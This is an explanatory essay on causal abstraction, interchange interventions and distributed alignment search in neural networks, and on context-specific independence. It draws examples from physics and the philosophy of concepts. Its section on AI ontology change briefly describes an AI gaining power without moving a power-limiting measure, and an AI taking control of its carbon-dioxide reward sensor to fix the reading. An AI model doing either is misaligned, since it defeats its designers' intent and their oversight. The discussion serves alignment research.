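# Context-specific independence as a basis for locally valid causal abstractions

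## What are causal models, and when does one abstract another?

A causal model consists of variables and rules that determine each variable's value from the values of others. It can predict what happens when someone intervenes to change a variable, which a record of what tends to occur together cannot. A system usually has many causal models, some detailed and some coarse. A coarse model is a causal abstraction of a detailed one when it correctly predicts the effects of interventions. In AI research, the detailed model is often a neural network with thousands or millions of internal quantities, and the coarse one is an account that a person can follow, with perhaps four or five variables.

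A person's concept may fit a neural network only in some situations. Suppose a network predicts the temperature in the front room of a two-room flat, with a heater in each room and a connecting door. A person explains the temperature by how many heaters are on. While the door is open, this is a good explanation, and some pattern inside the network may behave exactly as a count of heaters should. When the door is shut, the back heater no longer affects the front room, and the network may then contain nothing that works as a count. It seems sensible to say that the person's concept matches something in the network while the door is open, but this claim needs a definition and a test before anyone should accept it. Statisticians and computer scientists use the term context-specific independence for an influence that vanishes at particular values of another variable. The literature on it is separate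 from the literature on causal abstraction, and no published paper appears to base causal abstraction on context-specific independence.

### A flat with two heaters

The flat is an invented example with five variables. A is 1 when someone is at home, H₁ is 1 when the front heater is on, H₂ is 1 when the back heater is on, and C is 1 when the connecting door is open. Each of these is 0 otherwise. T is the temperature in the front room. People at home tend to switch heaters on, so arrows run from A to H₁ and H₂. Arrows also run to T from H₁, H₂ and C. Each arrow points from cause to effect, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting variable, so the graph is a directed acyclic graph.

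Each variable also has a conditional probability table, which lists the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of its parents, the variables with arrows into it. The graph and the tables together form a Bayesian network, and multiplying the matching table entries gives the probability of any complete state of the flat. In this example, someone is at home half the time, and each heater is on with probability 0.9 when someone is at home and 0.2 when nobody is.

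Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one of them does not change the probabilities of the other. In the heater example, the back heater is on with probability 0.55 overall. Learning that the front heater is on raises this to about 0.77, because someone is probably at home. But once we know that someone is at home, the probability is 0.9 whether or not the front heater is on.

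A criterion called d-separation finds such independences from the graph alone. The textbook chapter *Multivariate Causal Models* gives Judea Pearl's definition. A set S of variables blocks a path between two others if the path contains a chain (X → M → Y) or a fork (X ← M → Y) with M in S, or a collider (X → M ← Y) with neither M nor anything downstream of M in S. When S blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given S. In the flat, {A} blocks the fork H₁ ← A → H₂, and the collider H₁ → T ← H₂ stays blocked as long as nobody reads the thermometer. Reading it opens the path. If the door is open and the room has exactly one heater's worth of extra warmth, then the back heater must be off if the front one is on.

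*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) counts Y as a parent of X if changing Y changes X under at least one setting of the remaining variables. The arrow from the back heater to T therefore stays in the graph even though the heater has no direct influence on T whenever the door is shut. Because d-separation works from the arrows, it cannot distinguish the case where the door is shut from the case where it is open.

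Structural equations do register it. They replace the tables with functions, one for each variable that has causes inside the model:

T = 12 + 4·H₁ + 4·C·H₂

Each heater adds four degrees, but the back heater's term disappears when C = 0. Where chance enters, as it does in people's habits with heaters, the equation takes an extra input from an exogenous variable, one whose value comes from outside the model. A context is an assignment of values to some of a model's variables, such as C = 0. (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, use the word more narrowly, for an assignment to all the exogenous variables at once.)

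An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a constant. For example, do(H₁ = 1) means that someone forces the front heater on, whatever the people in the flat would have done. Forcing it on gives no evidence about who is at home, so the probability that the back heater is on stays at 0.55, whereas seeing the front heater on had raised it to 0.77. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* counts predictions of this kind, along with counterfactual claims, among the things a causal model entails. A coarse model must preserve these predictions to count as a model of the same system.

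### Two routes to one answer

The modern definition comes from Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*. It uses a low-level model, a high-level model, and a set of allowed interventions for each. A map τ turns every low-level state into a high-level state. A second map ω turns every allowed low-level intervention into an allowed high-level one, and every allowed high-level intervention corresponds to at least one low-level one. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level model if, for every allowed low-level intervention i, carrying out i in the low-level model and translating the resulting states with τ gives the same probabilities over high-level states as carrying out ω(i) in the high-level model.

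In the flat example, this works in one case and fails in another. Let N = H₁ + H₂ be the number of heaters that are on, and let the high-level model contain A, N and T.

| H₁ | H₂ | N | T with the door open | T with the door shut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 16 | 12 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 20 | 16 |

With the door fixed open, forcing the front heater on and the back one off translates into do(N = 1), and so does the reverse. Both interventions give 16 degrees, which matches the high-level equation T = 12 + 4N. The equation is also correct for N = 0 and N = 2. The high-level model also needs a table of probabilities for N. When someone is at home, the probabilities that zero, one or two heaters are on are 0.01, 0.18 and 0.81. So with the door open, the transformation is exact for interventions that set A, both heaters together, or T.

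When the door is fixed shut, the same two interventions still translate into do(N = 1), but one yields 16 degrees and the other 12. No equation for T in terms of N can return both, because N doesn't record which heater is on. Replacing N with the state of the front heater, H₁, would work here, with T = 12 + 4H₁.

Rubenstein and colleagues recall that medical researchers once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and got conflicting results from trials of different diets. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL cholesterol, which is harmful, and HDL cholesterol, which is protective. A diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL can have the same effect on the total but opposite effects on the heart. Raising total cholesterol is therefore not a well-defined intervention, because its effect depends on how one raises it.

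Rubenstein and colleagues also prove a positive result for linear systems. Suppose there are n causes and m effects, and a matrix of coefficients gives the strength of each cause's influence on each effect. The average cause and the average effect form an exact transformation of the full system if every column of the matrix has the same sum a, meaning that every cause has the same total influence. For the two heaters, the matrix is the single row (4, 4) when the door is open, which meets the condition, and (4, 0) when it is shut, which does not. The coefficient linking the averages is na/m. Their paper prints it as a/m, which would give half the true effect in the flat, but a later restatement by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern gives the correct coefficient.

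Whether an abstraction is exact depends on which interventions are allowed. If the list included forcing on the front heater alone, ω would have nothing to map that intervention to, since N could then be 1 or 2. Rubenstein and colleagues stress that their own examples would stop being exact if they allowed more interventions. They also require ω to preserve order, so that adding an intervention at the low level never contradicts what has already happened at the high level. Without this rule, they can construct a pair of models in which the untouched low-level system corresponds to a high-level system that someone has intervened on.

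### Constructive abstraction

Exact transformation is too permissive. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) shows this with two "completely unrelated" models. In each, the only allowed intervention is doing nothing, and all the probability is on a single setting of the exogenous variables, so only one state ever occurs. If τ maps every state of one model to the one state that occurs in the other, each model is an exact transformation of the other. With few allowed interventions, or few states that ever occur, the definition places almost no constraint on the high-level model. Restricting an abstraction to one context removes states and interventions, so it risks the same problem.

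Their repair requires the two routes to agree for every setting of the exogenous variables, so that they can't appear to agree only because of a convenient probability distribution. Every high-level state must also be the image of some low-level state. Finally, the modeller no longer chooses ω, which is instead derived from τ. If translating all the low-level states compatible with a low-level intervention gives exactly the set of high-level states compatible with some high-level intervention, then ω maps the first intervention to the second. Otherwise ω is undefined there. Forcing the front heater on and the back heater off leaves exactly the high-level states with N = 1, so it maps to do(N = 1). Forcing the front heater on and leaving the back heater free allows the states with N = 1 or N = 2, which no single intervention on N picks out. Beckers and Halpern give a larger example of the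 same difficulty, in which the high-level model of an election groups 99 voters into three blocs of 33. Making voter number 3 vote yes has no clear counterpart among interventions on the blocs' totals.

Constructive abstraction adds one more demand, that the high-level variables come from separate groups of low-level variables. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes it as the strongest notion in Beckers and Halpern's series and as particularly useful for AI models. Geiger and colleagues build their version on an alignment, which has two components:

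- a partition of the low-level variables, with one group for each high-level variable and a remainder that the high-level model ignores;
- for each high-level variable, a value map from the settings of its group to the variable's own values.

In the flat with the door open, the group for N is {H₁, H₂} and its value map is addition. A and T each have a group of one, with the identity as value map. Putting the value maps side by side gives τ, and τ gives ω by the rule above. The high-level model H is a constructive abstraction of the low-level model L under this alignment if, for every low-level intervention i on which ω is defined,

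τ(L[i]) = H[ω(i)]

where L[i] is the complete state that L settles into under i, and H[ω(i)] is the same for H. This is the commuting equation: intervening and then translating gives what translating and then intervening gives. Beckers and Halpern require every value map to cover all the settings of its group, while Geiger and colleagues also admit partial maps, which leave some settings without a value.

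Satisfying the equation takes more than accurate prediction. A high-level model can forecast the temperature correctly every day of the year and still violate the equation if the heaters always went on and off together on those days. Only interventions that switch the heaters separately would reveal that N was the wrong summary. Beckers and colleagues illustrate the requirement with El Niño, where the low-level model has wind speeds and sea surface temperatures on a grid across the equatorial Pacific and the high-level model has one variable for wind and one for sea temperature. The researchers who built the high-level model wanted an intervention on the wind variable to have a well-defined effect on the sea temperature variable, no matter which wind pattern realised it. They achieved this only approximately, as is usual in practice.

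### Testing the equation inside a network

A neural network is already a causal model. Its variables are the activations, the numbers that its units take on while it processes an input, and its weights fix the equations. Researchers can read and overwrite every activation exactly, but they lack the value map. An activation can be any real number, and most settings of a group of activations have no obvious meaning in human terms.

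Interchange interventions avoid this problem. The experimenter runs the network on a base input but overwrites some of its activations with the values they take on a second input, the source. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) explain in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* that activations obtained this way stand for the value the high-level variable has on the source input. The experimenter then makes the same swap in the high-level model and compares the outputs. This procedure defines the value map only for activations that some input produces. If two inputs produce the same activations but the high-level variable has different values on them, the procedure fails to define the map consistently, and the abstraction does not hold under the alignment.

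Geiger and colleagues use a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the correct output is True if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. Suppose the base input is triangle, triangle, triangle, square. The first pair matches, the second does not, and the output is False. In the source input, square, triangle, triangle, triangle, the first pair does not match. If the algorithm runs on the base input but uses the first pair's result from the source, neither pair counts as a match and the output changes to True. A network that implements the algorithm must also change its output to True when the activations aligned with the first pair's result are replaced with those from the source input. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of base and source for swapping one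 intermediate result and 531,441 for swapping both from separate sources. Geiger and colleagues set the network's weights by hand, and its output matches the algorithm's in every case.

Trained networks seldom match a high-level model perfectly, so researchers usually report a proportion. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions for which the network and the high-level model give the same output. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) states that a score of 1 for all variables means that all possible interventions have the same effect in both models. In practice, researchers sample the interventions, so the score depends on which inputs they draw. The score is also an average, so a value of 0.9 may come from errors spread evenly over the inputs or from a map between the models that works perfectly in one kind of situation and badly in another.

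It remains to find the right group of activations. Early work tried out sets of individual neurons one after another, which is slow, and which presupposes that a concept occupies neurons of its own. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show with a tiny network how this can go wrong. The network computes the logical AND of two inputs x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, through two hidden units:

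h₁ = 0.94·x₁ − 0.34·x₂  
h₂ = 0.34·x₁ + 0.94·x₂

The network outputs True when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, which happens only for the input (1, 1). Suppose h₁ represents the first input and h₂ the second. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), taking the first input from the source should then change the output to True. But h₁ from the source is 0.60 and h₂ from the base is 0.94, which sum to 1.54, so the network still outputs False and the alignment fails. The weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so the network represents each input along a direction that combines both neurons. Rotating the hidden values back recovers x₁ and x₂ exactly. If we replace the first recovered coordinate with its value from the source and rotate forward again, the hidden values become 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, so the network outputs True.

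Distributed alignment search, or DAS, looks for such directions automatically. For a layer with activations h, it seeks a matrix R whose rows are perpendicular directions of unit length. The rows span a linear subspace of the layer, and R·h gives the coordinates of h within it. An interchange intervention on the subspace replaces the base activations with

h_base + Rᵀ(R·h_source − R·h_base)

so that the part of h inside the subspace comes from the source and everything else stays as it was. As *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes, the method sets aside a leftover subspace for activity that has no bearing on the high-level variables. DAS begins with a guess at R, performs many swaps, measures how far the network's outputs are from those of the high-level model, and adjusts R by gradient descent to shrink the gap. The network and the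 high-level model stay frozen, and only the alignment changes. On a network trained for hierarchical equality, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 where the best search over groups of neurons reached 0.60.

DAS optimises the same score it reports, so a high IIA needs careful interpretation. Geiger and colleagues ran the search on untrained networks with random weights, which solve the task no better than chance. The search could not raise IIA at all when the hidden layers were small, but it could when they were orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input, because they contained more random structure to exploit. A low score is also ambiguous. DAS fits one R to all the inputs in its training set, so a direction that carries the count of heaters only while the door is open would get a middling average score, much like a direction that carries the count poorly on all inputs.

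## Which human concepts apply in some contexts and fail in others?

The flat with two heaters is invented, but physics has at least two concepts in real use that behave like the number of heaters, and they fail in different ways. Once bodies move fast, Newton's "mass" matches one quantity for some purposes and another quantity for others. Once water is hot enough, the distinction between liquid and gas stops matching anything.

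### Newton's mass

In Newtonian mechanics a single number does several jobs. A body's momentum is its mass times its velocity. The force needed to accelerate it is its mass times the acceleration. The number also stays the same however fast the body moves and whoever measures it. No single quantity in Einstein's special relativity does all of this. There, as LibreTexts' *Momentum* derives, momentum is

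p = m·v / √(1 − v²)

where v is the speed as a fraction of the speed of light. The m in this formula is the rest mass, the value that someone moving along with the body would measure. Physicists can keep the Newtonian form of the law by defining a relativistic mass, M = m/√(1 − v²), so that p = M·v. But M grows with speed, so observers who move differently disagree about it.

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Relativistic mass divided by rest mass |
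|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00005 |
| 10% | 1.005 |
| 50% | 1.15 |
| 90% | 2.29 |

Newton would not have detected the difference between the two quantities in anything he weighed. Mercury, the fastest planet, moves at about 47 km/s, and at that speed they differ by roughly one part in 80 million.

The philosopher Hartry Field argued in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) that no fact settles whether Newton's "mass" referred to relativistic mass or rest mass. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998) summarises his view as the claim that Newtonian "mass" partially refers to both.

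Partial reference needs a rule for deciding which sentences are true. Frost-Arnold and Beebe, in *Confused Terms in Ordinary Language*, explain Field's rule with a story about Fred, who buys an ant colony and gives the name Charley to what he thinks is its only big ant. The colony actually has two. A sentence about Charley is true if it is true of both big ants, false if false of both, and otherwise neither. So "Charley is an ant" is true, but "Charley is eating" is neither true nor false when only one of them is eating.

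The same rule applies to Newtonian sentences. "A loaded cart has more mass than the same cart empty" is true whether "mass" means relativistic mass or rest mass, provided the carts move at the same speed. "Momentum is mass times velocity" is true only of relativistic mass, and "A body's mass does not depend on its speed" is true only of rest mass, so neither sentence has a truth value. But the sentence that joins them with "and" is false, because no single quantity makes both halves true.

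Some philosophers prefer to say that a confused name refers to nothing, which makes every simple sentence containing it false, or else neither true nor false. Frost-Arnold and Beebe asked people with no training in the subject to judge such sentences. The participants treated confused names as able to refer to one or more things, which fits this view badly. But Field's rule also has an awkward consequence, because it makes "Charley is Ant A" neither true nor false, when many people would call it false.

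In Field's proposal, Newtonian "mass" could refer to either rest mass or relativistic mass. At low speed the two are so close that either will do. At 90% of light speed we have to choose between them, and the right choice depends on which Newtonian law we want to keep. The proposal therefore doesn't quite give a separate map for each context, because the speed determines whether the choice matters but not which choice is right.

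Two candidates are not always enough. The physicist Matt Strassler points out that relativistic mass, M, preserves the momentum law but does not always preserve "force equals mass times acceleration." The second law holds with M when the force is sideways to the motion, because such a force leaves the speed, and therefore M, unchanged. Strassler's post mistakenly says it holds when the force points along the motion. In that case M changes as well as v, and the ratio of force to acceleration becomes m/(1 − v²)^(3/2), where m is the rest mass and v is a fraction of light speed. At 90% of light speed, this is about 12 times the rest mass. Petkov notes in *On Relativistic Mass* that Einstein defined separate "longitudinal" and "transverse" masses in 1905 and later avoided relativistic mass altogether.

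Philip Kitcher's rival account comes closer to one map per context. On his view, a term has a "reference potential", a set of ways in which speakers fix what it refers to, and different uses of the same word can refer to different things. The main difficulty, as Thorsteinsson (2017) describes it in *Making Full Use of Heterogeneous Reference Potential*, is that later readers select the beliefs that fix the reference of each use, knowing how the science turned out. The original speakers did not make this selection. Anyone who sorts a neural network's inputs into contexts after seeing where a concept fits faces much the same difficulty.

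### Liquid and gas

At 100 °C and ordinary pressure, boiling water has a density of about 958 kg/m³ and the steam above it about 0.6. No uniform sample of water in equilibrium at that temperature has a density in between. If we compress the steam at that temperature, it condenses rather than gradually becoming as dense as the liquid. We can therefore clearly classify such a sample as liquid or gas by which side of the gap its density falls on.

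The gap narrows as the temperature rises. These are the densities, from standard steam tables, of liquid and steam that are in contact with each other:

| Temperature | Pressure | Liquid | Steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 °C | 0.1 MPa | 958 kg/m³ | 0.6 kg/m³ |
| 300 °C | 8.6 MPa | 712 kg/m³ | 46 kg/m³ |
| 350 °C | 16.5 MPa | 575 kg/m³ | 114 kg/m³ |
| 370 °C | 21.0 MPa | 451 kg/m³ | 202 kg/m³ |
| 374 °C | 22.1 MPa | 322 kg/m³ | 322 kg/m³ |

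The last row is the critical point. Above 374 °C, raising the pressure makes water denser without any jump, and no surface forms between two phases, so there is no basis for calling the water "liquid" or "gas". The map from densities to these two values is therefore partial, defined only below the critical temperature.

Someone could still assign a value by convention, for example by calling everything above the critical temperature a gas. But water at 400 °C and 60 MPa has a density of about 612 kg/m³, which is denser than liquid water boiling at 350 °C. Another option is to draw the line at the critical density, 322 kg/m³, though nothing in particular happens to hot water as it crosses that line. Physicists do sometimes separate "liquid-like" from "gas-like" states by where some property peaks, such as the heat capacity or the compressibility. These peaks lie close together near the critical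 point but separate further away from it, so the boundary depends on the property one picks.

Liquid water can even become steam without boiling. If cold water is compressed to 25 MPa, heated to 450 °C, brought down to atmospheric pressure, and then cooled to 120 °C, it changes gradually from liquid to steam, with no definite moment of transition.

The old word "mass" could refer to more than one quantity in the newer theory. "Liquid" and "gas" are well-defined alternatives in one region, but neither applies in another.

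### Open texture and patches

The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann thought that most empirical concepts were open to surprises of this kind. In *Why Open Texture?*, Imocrante and Zanetti (2020) give the example of a cat, Tibbles, that looks and behaves like any other cat but can grow to a giant size. Waismann held in 1945 that our existing use of "cat" does not settle whether Tibbles is an enormous cat or was never a cat at all. He called this feature open texture. It differs from ordinary vagueness, where people already hesitate over familiar cases, such as how many grains make a heap. A concept with open texture may work for every case anyone has met and still not settle a new one.

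*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticizes Waismann for not satisfactorily separating points about meaning from points about knowledge. The Tibbles example could involve either. We might examine the animal's ancestry and decide that it is a cat after all, in which case there was no problem with the word and we only lacked information. Hot compressed water is a clearer example of a problem with meaning, because we can know its density, temperature and pressure as exactly as we like and the question "liquid or gas?" still has no answer.

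Waismann's surprises arise outside a concept's normal range of use, whereas Mark Wilson's *Wandering Significance* (2006) describes irregularities well inside it. According to Milkov (2010), in *Mark Wilson, Wandering Significance*, the book argues against the overoptimistic belief that people can form concepts with sharp, objectively assessable boundaries. One of Wilson's examples is "hardness". An engineer tests steel by pressing a hard point into it, while a mineralogist checks which stones scratch which. Another test measures how a small hammer bounces when dropped on the material, which works well for steel but would rank rubber as hard. Each method suits certain materials and measures a somewhat different physical property. Wilson calls such a region of use a patch, and a collection of linked patches a façade. Speakers move between patches without noticing because the word stays the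 same.

Patches may also fail to combine consistently. Wilson's example is the square root. If we start with 1 as the square root of 1 and follow the root continuously as the number under it goes once round zero in the complex plane, we return to the starting point with a root of −1. Each small step is correct, but the steps do not combine into one function with a single value at each point. Similarly, if we carry the label "liquid" along the path round water's critical point and change it only when something changes abruptly, we end up calling steam a liquid.

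Brandom calls Wilson's approach "strikingly original and genuinely deep" in *Platforms Patchworks and Parking Garages*. Wilson's notion of a patch is loose, and De Benedetto (2021), in *Taming Conceptual Wanderings*, tries to make it exact with tools from the formal philosophy of science. In De Benedetto's account, each patch is a small theory, and a façade is a network of these theories with weaker constraints between them than earlier frameworks required.

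We still need a way to tell where a patch ends. *How theoretical terms effectively refer* (Rivat, 2025) offers a test for physics. A term refers to something only if that thing can be specified within the range of parameters over which the theory makes accurate predictions. For example, Ernest Rutherford's experiments in the early 1910s, with charged particles fired at metal foil, showed that atoms have a small, heavy centre but could not resolve anything smaller. On Rivat's account, Rutherford's "atomic nucleus" therefore referred to the compact lump of charge but not to individual neutrons.

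Rivat adds that physicists can sometimes estimate the range before they have a better theory. Galileo's law gives every falling body the same constant acceleration g. Suppose we suspect that this fails at great heights. We can then write the acceleration at height z as

g·(1 + a₁·z/z₀ + a₂·(z/z₀)² + …)

where z₀ is an unknown large distance and the a's are unknown coefficients. When z is much smaller than z₀ the corrections are tiny, whatever theory eventually explains them. Newton's theory later supplied the values: z₀ is the radius of the Earth and a₁ is −2, so at a height of 10 km the constant-g law is wrong by about 0.3%. The advantage of this approach is that measured accuracy sets the boundary, which leaves less room for an interpreter's wishes. Rivat expects it to be harder to apply outside physics, where fewer of the relevant conditions are numbers. To delimit the old chemical term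 "phlogiston", for instance, one needs a list of substances and reactions as well.

### One concept or several?

Many philosophers would reply that a concept which shifts like this is several concepts sharing a word. Norton (2017), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, collects the classic statements of this view. Thomas Kuhn held that Newtonian and Einsteinian mass are different things because only Newtonian mass is conserved. He insisted that we must not conceive them to be the same even at low speeds, where the same measurements serve for both. Paul Feyerabend distinguished them because classical mass belongs to the body itself, whereas relativistic mass is a relation between the body and a frame of reference. The Newtonian concept could be split further, since *What is mass?* (2005) describes it as having fragmented into inertial, active gravitational and passive gravitational mass.

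*The Newtonian Limit* defends the opposite view, that the word "mass" has always referred to rest mass, because rest mass has the same value in every frame, as Newton thought mass did. This account is simple, but it implies that Newton's momentum law is slightly false of every moving body, even though another quantity in the newer theory satisfies the law exactly.

Norton thinks that the dispute depends on how close together the possible referents are. If someone weighs a bag of coins that are each about 5 g and gets 51 g, they will conclude that there are ten coins, since no bag holds 10.2, and the small error doesn't affect the count. Mathematical functions can be much closer together. Near zero, y = x and y = sin x are almost equal, but they are different functions, and a slight change in a description can change which one it refers to. If possible referents are as far apart as whole numbers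 of coins, "mass" can keep its referent through a large change of theory, but if they are as close together as functions, almost any change will give it a different one. Rest mass and relativistic mass look more like the pair of functions, since they are equal at zero speed and differ more as speed increases.

The question becomes more practical if we ask it in terms of interventions, though none of these philosophers does so. Adding material to a body raises its rest mass and its relativistic mass by the same factor, while speeding it up raises only its relativistic mass. So a model in which people can add material but all speeds are fixed near zero needs only one variable called "mass". If people can also accelerate bodies to 90% of light speed, the model needs either a second variable or a rule about which quantity "mass" stands for in which law. Similarly, a single count of the heaters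 was enough until someone could switch them separately with the door shut. On this view, whether there is one concept or several depends partly on what we want to do with it.

### When an AI changes its model of the world

The same difficulty appears in AI research as a problem about goals. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent whose goal refers to things in its ontology, the states and objects in its model of the world. In one example, an agent that knows classical physics has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers have defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms. Its goal would then have no definite meaning in the new model, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis.

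De Blanc rejects the easy solution of defining the goal by the agent's own sensor readings, which don't change when the model does. Builders care about what happens in the world, and the readings are only a proxy that the agent might learn to manipulate.

He proposes translating each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one, with a second map to translate back. If the agent translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts the result of an action there, and translates the prediction back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The same should work in the other direction, and the two models' predictions of what the sensors will show should also match. An algorithm starts with random maps and gradually adjusts them to reduce the total mismatch. This resembles the commuting equation for causal abstraction, except that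 the match need only be approximate and the maps can be probabilistic.

De Blanc tested the algorithm on an agent whose goal is to be at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent can observe only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It initially models the corridor as having four positions, then discovers that there are five. In the best of ten runs, the algorithm mapped each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one. It mapped the new second and fourth positions to the old second and third, respectively, and split the middle position almost equally between those two, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The translated goal therefore assigned a value of 1 to the right-hand end and 0 everywhere else, as one would hope.

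If the agent had instead wanted to stand in the second of the four positions, it would now value the middle of the corridor at 0.503. That number might mean that the middle is half of what the agent wanted, that the agent is unsure, or that the old concept doesn't apply there. The method can't distinguish these cases because the probabilities for each new state have to add up to 1, which means it can't leave a state without a value. For water above the critical point, it would have to divide every state between liquid and gas. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. He also suggests giving values to only some states of a single model and letting the agent generalise to the rest, which is closer to starting from a partial map.

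John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* starts with a more basic question, whether an old concept corresponds to anything. People care mostly about latent variables, the things in their model of the world that they infer rather than observe, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. They want these things to actually be as they hope, not just to believe that they are. But if someone wants ghosts to be happy, an AI can't help make that true because ghosts don't exist.

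Wentworth asks whether each latent variable corresponds to something in the world or in another model, and if so, to what. An AI cannot avoid this question by adopting the human's model, which may predict badly. If the AI uses its own model, the things the human cares about may be undefined in it. Wentworth offers no general solution, but he explains why some concepts are safer than others. "Tree" marks a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, so we can learn something about one tree by examining another. An alien with a very different model could discover that pattern and use it to make predictions.

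The essay treats each concept as either having a referent, like trees, or lacking one, like ghosts. For water, the distinction between liquid and gas has a referent below 374 °C but not above it. Below that temperature, the distinction easily passes the test of predictive power, since knowing which it is lets us predict whether the water will form a surface and roughly how dense it is. Above it, the question "liquid or gas?" has no answer, so we can't use one to make predictions. We would therefore need to ask Wentworth's questions separately for each temperature range.

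Stuart Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for what happens between the two ranges, when a concept that works in typical situations fails in more general ones. For instance, some researchers have tried to stop an AI from gaining too much power by limiting changes in how well it could achieve various goals. This ability is a good indicator of power in typical situations, but in others an AI can gain power without changing the measure. Armstrong's remedy is concept extrapolation, which means extending the idea of power from the cases where people understand it to those where the usual indicators disagree. De Blanc instead translates the new model back into the old concept. Extrapolation suits "power", which still seems to mean something in strange situations, but it suits "liquid" less well, since any extension above the critical point would be arbitrary.

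*Technical model refinement formalism* expresses the idea mathematically. It defines a model as a set of features, a set of environments and a probability distribution, and aims to describe the move from one imperfect model to another. Suppose an AI's reward depends on a sensor that measures carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, and the designers want the AI to reduce the real concentration. Across ordinary environments the reading and the concentration rise and fall together, so either could represent what the designers want. If the new model includes environments in which the AI has taken control of the sensor, the two no longer move together there. The formalism doesn't require us to specify what distinguishes the new environments from the old ones, but here we can easily do so by adding a feature for whether someone has tampered with the sensor. The reading depends on the concentration when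 nobody has tampered with the sensor, but is independent of it when the AI has fixed the reading at a number of its own choosing.

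## What is context-specific independence, and how is it written down?

The reading of the carbon dioxide sensor is independent of the real concentration in one context but not in another. Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues (1996), in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks*, gave a general definition of independences like this one. Take four sets of variables X, Y, Z and C with no members in common, and let c be one assignment of values to C. X and Y are independent given Z in the context c if

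P(X | Y, Z, c) = P(X | Z, c)

for all values of Y and Z that have a positive probability of occurring together with c. Ordinary conditional independence requires this equation for every assignment to C. Context-specific independence (CSI) requires it only for c.

*Identifying Causal Effects via Context-specific Independence Relations* (Tikka, Hyttinen and Karvanen, 2020) gives the example of an antibiotic whose dose normally affects the number of bacteria, but is independent of it if a mutation has made the bacteria resistant. The context can also determine which of two variables has an influence. *Exploiting Contextual Independence In Probabilistic Inference* (Poole and Zhang, 2003) describes a house with central air conditioning, where the indoor temperature depends on the thermostat setting but not the weather while the system is on, and on the weather but not the thermostat setting while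 it is off.

In the flat with two heaters, the temperature T is independent of the back heater given the front heater, in the context C = 0, when the door is shut. The condition "given the front heater" is necessary because the heaters tend to be on together. In this context, T is 16 degrees exactly when the front heater is on, but the probability of 16 degrees is still about 0.77 if the back heater is on and about 0.28 if it is off. The back heater doesn't affect T, but its state is evidence about whether the front heater is on. Once we know the front heater's state, the back heater's state adds no information about T.

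The requirement of positive probability also matters. If nobody ever ran the back heater with the door shut, T would count under the definition as independent of the heater in that context, but only because there would be no case to compare.

### Deleting arrows

The main example in Boutilier and colleagues is a variable X with three parents, U, V and W, each true or false. The full table for X has eight rows, one for each combination of the parents' values. When U is true, X has the same distribution whatever V and W are, so four rows reduce to one. The other four rows may all differ, so there are at most five distributions to specify.

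An arrow that makes no difference in a context, such as the one from V to X while U is true, is "vacuous" there. To find vacuous arrows we only need the table of the variable they point to. We hold the context and the other parents fixed, change the one parent, and see whether the distribution changes. (The paper's formula for a vacuous arrow leaves out the other parents, but the accompanying check goes through all their values. The figures of 0.77 and 0.28 show why it has to.)

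We can also use these local checks to find independences between variables that are further apart. We delete every arrow that is vacuous in the context and apply d-separation to the remaining graph, treating the context's variables as known. If this separates two variables, they are CSI-separated. In the flat with the door shut, we delete the arrow from the back heater to T. The only remaining path between the back heater and T runs through A (whether someone is at home) and then the front heater, so knowing A is enough to block it.

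With the door open, reading the thermometer made the two heaters dependent because T was a common effect of both. T is no longer a common effect once the door is shut, so the heaters stay independent given A even after someone reads T.

Boutilier and colleagues prove that CSI-separation is sound, meaning that every independence it finds is real. They also state that, for any graph and list of vacuous arrows, some distribution has only the independences that CSI-separation finds. Examples in *Labeled Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Pensar, Nyman and colleagues, 2013) contradict this latter claim. The following case has the same structure as those examples.

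Three rooms stand in a row, with a heater in the back room. A sliding panel always covers either the doorway between the back and middle rooms or the one between the middle and front rooms. The graph needs an arrow from the heater to the middle room's temperature, and another from there to the front room's temperature, because each influence is real for one position of the panel. But no heat gets from the heater to the front room (ignoring warm air already in the middle room when someone moves the panel). If we fix the panel in either position, CSI-separation shows that the heater and the front room are independent. If we leave the panel's position unspecified, no arrow is vacuous, so the path looks open and CSI-separation does not detect the independence. We have to check each position separately and then combine the results.

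A single graph with all the arrows can therefore contain a path that exists in no context.

### Tables as trees

Many rows of a full table may contain the same distribution. Boutilier and colleagues replace the table with a tree that tests one parent at a time and has a distribution at the end of each branch. For the temperature in the flat, the tree could test the door first. If the door is shut, it tests only the front heater, which gives two endpoints. If the door is open, it tests both heaters, which gives four. The tree has six endpoints in total, compared with eight rows in the table.

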